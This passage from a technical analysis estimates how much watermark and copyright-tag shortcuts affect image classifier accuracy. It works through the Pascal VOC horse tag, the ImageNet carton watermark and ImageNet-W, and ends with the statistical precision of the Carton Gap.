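The real effect is probably smaller, because riders and fences also predict horses and the classifier could still use them without the tag. Also, about four-fifths of the horse photographs never had a tag, so erasing the tags from the test set can't change their scores.

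The tag alone can't produce an AP near 80. If the roughly 55 tagged horse photographs ranked first and all the others followed in random order, AP would be about 33, so the classifier must also rank most of the untagged horses high. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data. That seems too strong if only the tag is missing, but a horse grazing in a field would usually lack the rider and the hurdles too.

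A simple model gives a rough estimate of how AP changes when the tags change. In this model, the tag puts all 55 tagged horses at the top of the ranking, and the scores of the remaining photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, one for horses and one for everything else. Placing the curves 2.67 standard deviations apart reproduces the published AP.

| Change to the test photographs | Horse AP | mAP |
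|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60.0 |
| Tags erased, and those horses rank like other horses | 76 | 59.8 |
| Tags erased, and those horses rank last | 60 | 59.0 |
| Tags kept, and also added to 1% of the other photographs | 62 | 59.1 |

The two rows with erased tags are a mild case and an extreme one. In the mild case, the tag adds about 5 points of horse AP. The Fisher vector classifier stopped detecting the horse in both photographs that the researchers edited, so the true figure may be larger, but it seems very unlikely to reach 31.

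Adding the tag to 1% of the other photographs reduces accuracy about four times as much as the mild case does. These 47 photographs rank with the tagged horses at the top, which lowers precision at almost every level of recall. The real loss would be smaller if the tag didn't push every photograph that has it to the top.

None of these changes shifts mAP by much more than a point, and the neural network leads by 12 points. The tag matters mainly for the horse score, where it could hide a real difference between the two classifiers.

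A model can rely on a tag even when the tag has little effect on accuracy. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and varied the share of training photographs that had one. They found reliance on the watermark, but it had minimal impact on accuracy, so ordinary performance tests could miss it.

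### What the watermarks earn on ImageNet

The carton watermark is absent from the carton validation photographs, so it doesn't help ResNet-50 classify them, and its absence may lower accuracy. The network recognises 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation photographs. If the missing watermark explains the whole difference, the network misses 14 more of the 50 carton photographs than it otherwise would, which lowers its accuracy on all 50,000 validation photographs by 0.03 percentage points. Recognising every carton would raise overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

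The figure of 14 is uncertain. An accuracy of 48% on 50 photographs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 62%. Cartons may also be harder to classify than the average class for other reasons, in which case the watermark lowers accuracy by less.

The iStockphoto mark could slightly raise accuracy on Granny Smith apples. It appears on 4.1% of the training photographs for that class, and the same share of the 50 validation photographs would be about two. Even if the classifier got both right only because of the mark, overall accuracy would rise by just 0.004 percentage points.

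Small gains in many classes could still add up. If watermarks helped a classifier get five more validation photographs right in each of 100 ImageNet classes, its overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point. Some evidence suggests that text is useful in several classes. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a neuron in an ImageNet network that responds to text in or over a picture. The 500 photographs that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, and some of those classes supplied far more than others. But in some of these photographs the text is part of the object, so the count doesn't show how much accuracy comes from watermarks.

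An experiment by Li and colleagues gives a more direct estimate. They retrained ResNet-50's last layer on the ImageNet photographs together with copies that had random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in random places, which makes such text a poor predictor of any class. Accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs was 76.32%, compared with 76.39% after retraining without the added text.

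The difference is 35 photographs out of 50,000, which could easily be chance. Text in these scripts therefore seems to add very little to ResNet-50's accuracy on the benchmark. But the earlier layers stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't measure what a network would score if it had never learned from watermarked photographs. It also doesn't cover Latin text such as the iStockphoto mark.

### How much of the ImageNet-W loss comes from "carton"

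On ImageNet-W, ResNet-50 loses 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability of "carton" rises by only 7.56 points, so the carton shortcut may not explain the whole loss. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy falls by 4.4 points and the probability of "carton" rises by 0.01.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the network gives "carton" some probability even when it isn't the top answer. (The figure can't be the share of photographs labelled "carton". On the 50 cartons it rises by 42.46 points for ResNet-50, and a share of 50 photographs can only change in steps of 2 points.)

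An average probability doesn't determine the number of errors. A rise of 7.56 points in the average probability of "carton" over 50,000 photographs could come from 3,780 photographs that go from 0% to 100%, or from 7,560 that go from 0% to 50%. "Carton" could be the top answer on all 7,560, since the remaining probability may be spread over many classes.

ResNet-50 had misclassified some of these photographs before the watermark was added, so classifying them as cartons does not lower its accuracy. The table is based on the assumption that 76% of the added carton probability falls on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, in line with its overall accuracy, and that all of it falls on photographs that the network now classifies as cartons.

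| Average probability when the network answers "carton" | New carton errors | Accuracy lost | Share of the 26.7-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,870 | 5.7 points | 22% |
| 60% | 4,790 | 9.6 points | 36% |
| 40% | 7,180 | 14.4 points | 54% |
| 30% | 9,580 | 19.2 points | 72% |

Carton errors make up less than half of the loss if their average probability is above 43%, which it probably is. Boreiko and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50's probabilities on ImageNet are somewhat higher than its accuracy justifies. If the model is still at least as confident as it is accurate on watermarked photographs, its top answers have an average probability of at least 49%, but its "carton" answers could be less confident than the rest.

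There is much less doubt about CLIP. A rise of 0.01 points equals about five photographs at full probability, while the accuracy loss equals about 2,200. Even if CLIP gave "carton" a probability of only 10% each time it chose it, the rise would account for about 50 carton errors.

One could measure how much accuracy any network loses to this shortcut by counting the photographs it classifies correctly without the watermark but labels "carton" with it. The code for the watermark is public, and the count takes only one pass over the validation set with the watermark and one without.

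### Hidden objects and other classes

The rest of the loss could come from the text hiding the object or pushing the network toward classes other than "carton". In a control with the letters "abcdefghijkl" in place of the Chinese phrase, ResNet-50 lost 5.5 points of accuracy and made only two more "carton" predictions, so lettering lowers accuracy even when it barely pushes the network toward that class. The denser Chinese characters may hide more of the object.

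When ResNet-50's last layer was retrained with random characters added, the model lost 5.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W, compared with 25.4 after ordinary retraining of that layer. The earlier layers were the same in both cases, so they must still have passed on enough information to recognise the object in most watermarked photographs. By this second estimate, text that hides the object beyond recognition can explain at most about 6 points of the loss.

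If carton errors account for 6 to 10 of the points ResNet-50 loses, other classes account for the remaining 11 to 15, roughly. This split is imprecise because it relies on the assumed probabilities in the table and combines results from slightly different versions of the network.

Bykov and colleagues suggest that the many class outputs sensitive to Chinese text could explain the average loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W. The text can cause an error by raising the output for a wrong class, such as "broom", above that of the correct class, or by lowering the correct class's output below a competitor's. Their measurements don't show how often either happens.

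*DORA* generated pictures to activate particular ResNet-18 class outputs as strongly as possible, and some of them contained patterns like Chinese writing. This suggests that the network had learned the writing as a sign of those classes, rather than that the writing merely disrupted its predictions.

Some errors caused by watermarks don't involve a class shortcut. Boreiko and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy from the iStockphoto watermark to the lines in its logo, and a model such as CLIP may make errors because it reads the watermark's text.

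The IN-W Gap and the Carton Gap can change independently. In *ImageNet-W*, the page that accompanies their code, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) list results for ViT-H, a large vision transformer that they retrained partly on watermarked pictures. Its loss on ImageNet-W fell from 3.5 points before retraining to 1.1 after, but its Carton Gap fell only from +30 to +28, a difference of one photograph.

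The accuracy drop on ImageNet-W and the Carton Gap can move in opposite directions. Training ResNet-50's last layer with EIIL increased the accuracy drop from 25.4 to more than 33 points but lowered the Carton Gap from +30 to +24.

### The loss when only some photographs have a watermark

ImageNet-W also has a watermark on every photograph, which is rare in practice. If only some photographs have one, the expected loss is

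expected loss = share of photographs with the watermark × loss when all have it

In the sample that Bykov and colleagues used, 2 in 1,000 images had Chinese watermarks. At that rate, ResNet-50 would lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. It would lose about 13 points on a wholesaler's catalogue with watermarks on half the images.

These figures assume that the watermarks lower accuracy as much as the phrase in ImageNet-W, the most harmful of the seven texts tested. The Chinese numerals lowered accuracy by 6.1 points when they were on every photograph, so they would lower it by about 3 points in the catalogue. The formula also assumes that the watermarked pictures are otherwise typical. If most of them show boxes, the watermark could raise accuracy.

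### How precise a Carton Gap can be

The IN-W Gap is measured on 50,000 photographs, so its sampling error is small. For ResNet-50, the 95% confidence margin is about ±0.4 percentage points. The Carton Gap is measured on only 50 photographs, so its sampling error is larger.

The watermark clearly raises ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The model's 40-point gap is a net gain of 20 correctly classified cartons. If the watermark corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, the gap in a large collection of similar cartons would probably lie between 26 and 55 points. If it also spoiled a few right answers, the range would be slightly wider.

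For smaller gaps, the number of answers the watermark spoiled matters more. OpenAI's CLIP had a net gain of six cartons. If the watermark corrected six answers and spoiled none, a change at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and spoiled two, the figure would be 11%. Li and colleagues report only the net change, so we can't tell which of these happened. The smallest gap in their main test, +6 for one of the SWAG networks, is a net gain of three cartons. Even if the watermark spoiled no answers, a change at least that lopsided would happen by chance 25% of the time.

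The difference between two networks' Carton Gaps is less certain than either gap alone. Each gap has a standard error of around 7 points, so the difference would have a standard error of around 10 if the errors were independent. A difference of less than 20 points, or ten cartons, could then be due to chance. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because all the networks were tested on the same 50 photographs and their errors partly cancel. But retraining a network also changes its gap by several points, which adds to the uncertainty.

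The change in carton probability avoids the 2-point steps, but it still depends on the same 50 photographs. Measuring a gap like ResNet-50's to within 5 points would take about 370 cartons. The training set has enough unmarked photographs of cartons, but the network was trained on them and would recognise too many. The test needs new unmarked photographs.
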